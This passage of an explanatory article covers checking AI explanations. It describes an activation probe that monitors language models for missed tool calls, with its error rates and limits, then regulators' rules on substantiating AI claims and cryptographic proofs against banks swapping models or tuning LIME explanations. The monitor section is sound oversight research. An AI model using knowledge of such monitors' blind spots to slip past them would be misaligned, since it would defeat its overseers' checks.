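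The tool probe seems more useful. On the held-out tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34 per cent of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. In the main test, the probe raised a false alarm on 23 per cent of the steps that needed no tool, so a bank would have to decide how many warnings its staff could handle.

The probe may not show what the model was about to do. Tatsat and Shater describe it as reading what the model signals internally, but they trained it on the correct next action, not on the model's own choice. It may therefore have learned to recognise situations that call for a tool, and the activations would contain that information whether or not the model used it. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the conversation would help to settle this.

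Setting the ten most important features to zero reversed 4 of 10 decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing random features made almost no difference. Tatsat and Shater also acknowledge that they removed the features from the probe's input, not from the model, so the test shows what the monitor relies on. In the Dallas experiment, researchers changed Claude Haiku itself and observed its answer. Tatsat and Shater leave that kind of test to future work.

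They also report that a simpler probe, trained directly on the activations, was more accurate (81.8 per cent for GPT-OSS and 81.0 for Gemma). They prefer the sparse autoencoder version because a reviewer can see which features set off a warning. That helps only if the features are informative, and a reviewer would learn little from the labels of the top ones, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

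Even so, the method gives the bank claims with measured error rates, and outsiders can try to repeat the results because both models are public. The paper doesn't report that Barclays uses the monitor on a working system. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) described this kind of interpretability as "not yet widely adopted". Industry interest is growing, though. In October, the trade publication Risk.net devoted a podcast to the two analysts' work (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, 2026).

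### What happens to a false claim?

In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out this rule in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the product, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser who refers to a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests prove", must have at least that much.

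The rule doesn't cover vague praise such as "AI you can trust," which no test could refute. "See the reasons behind every decision" is arguably a testable claim, and a vendor who makes it should have evidence that the reasons match what the model did. A survey of satisfied users would not provide that evidence, since people can be equally satisfied with empty explanations.

The FTC has applied the rule to AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of lacking evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when independent testing had found 53 per cent on general text. Both settlements require the companies to have evidence for such claims in future.

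Investors have separate protection against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC, Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' data to guide investments when the company had no such capability. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases which overseas workers were completing by hand.

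None of these cases was about explainability. They concerned whether a company used AI at all, how accurate the AI was or whether it was biased, all of which a regulator can establish from records and ordinary tests. To show that an explanation was false, the regulator would need to run experiments on the model. The vendor would also have a good defence if it had promised only "importance scores", because a SHAP value can be correct and still mislead customers. The IntelliVision case is the closest to an explainability case, since it concerned a property of the model that customers could not easily check themselves.

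Australian law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, even if the business did not intend to mislead anyone. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer regulator, can also send a business a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to provide information that could support its claim. The business does not have to prove the claim at that stage, but a vendor that had never compared its explanations with its model would have little information to provide.

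### Checking a secret model

Regulators act after a company has made a doubtful claim. Other checks could happen earlier, and some would let the company keep its model secret.

The most direct way to check a company's explanations is to give an auditor access to the system. An auditor who can run a lender's model can change the postcode, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. One who also has the weights can intervene on the model's internal states. An auditor inside Facebook could compare each explanation with the advertiser's instructions without buying any adverts, and could also examine the auction. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. But an audit covers the version of the model that the auditor saw and the inputs they tried. It cannot show that the company is still using the same model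 a month later, or that it uses that model for every customer.

Technical standards can make audits comparable, but what a certificate proves depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate shows that the company has procedures, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, but not that any particular explanation is true. To show that, a standard would have to specify a test, such as measuring how often the model behaves as its explanations predict when someone changes the input.

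Cryptography can help with the problem of swapped models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that wants to keep its model secret and has a motive to mislead the people it refuses. The bank could make decisions with one model and explain them with a more respectable one. It could also adjust LIME's settings for each customer until the explanation looked harmless.

Their system prevents both, using two tools. One is a *commitment*, a string of characters that the bank publishes in advance. The string reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the bank cannot later pretend that it belonged to different ones. The other is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The process has three steps:

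1. The bank commits to its model, and either commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
2. A customer sends their data, and the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof.
3. The customer's computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

A dishonest bank might also pick altered copies of the input that suit it. To prevent this, ExpProof has the bank and the customer each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the copies that LIME uses. Proving every step of LIME's search for the best-fitting weighted sum would take too long, so the bank runs the search in the ordinary way and proves only that the answer is the best, which takes much less computation. The proof uses a companion problem, any solution to which sets a lower limit on the error a weighted sum can have. If the error of the bank's answer equals that limit, no better answer exists.

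With standard LIME and small neural networks, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and the customer 0.12 seconds to check it. The tests also covered random forests, which combine many decision trees, but not language models.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME properly on the model it had committed to, but not that LIME's output describes that model well or that the data were correct. In the two-drug example, a hospital could obtain a valid proof for either of LIME's opposite scores for drug B by changing one setting. If the hospital commits to the setting in advance, it can't choose a different one for each patient, but it can still choose one that makes the model look good and use it for all of them.

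The same tools might be more useful for proving simpler statements. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a provider can prove that it is serving a particular model and not a cheaper one, even to a client who can only send it requests. A lender could in principle use such proofs to support a counterfactual such as "an income 5,000 higher would have been enough". It would prove what the committed model returns for the applicant's real data and for the same data with the higher income. The applicant could then be sure that the statement was true of the model without seeing the formula. They could also ask for the same proof with an unflagged postcode, but only if they knew that the model used postcodes.
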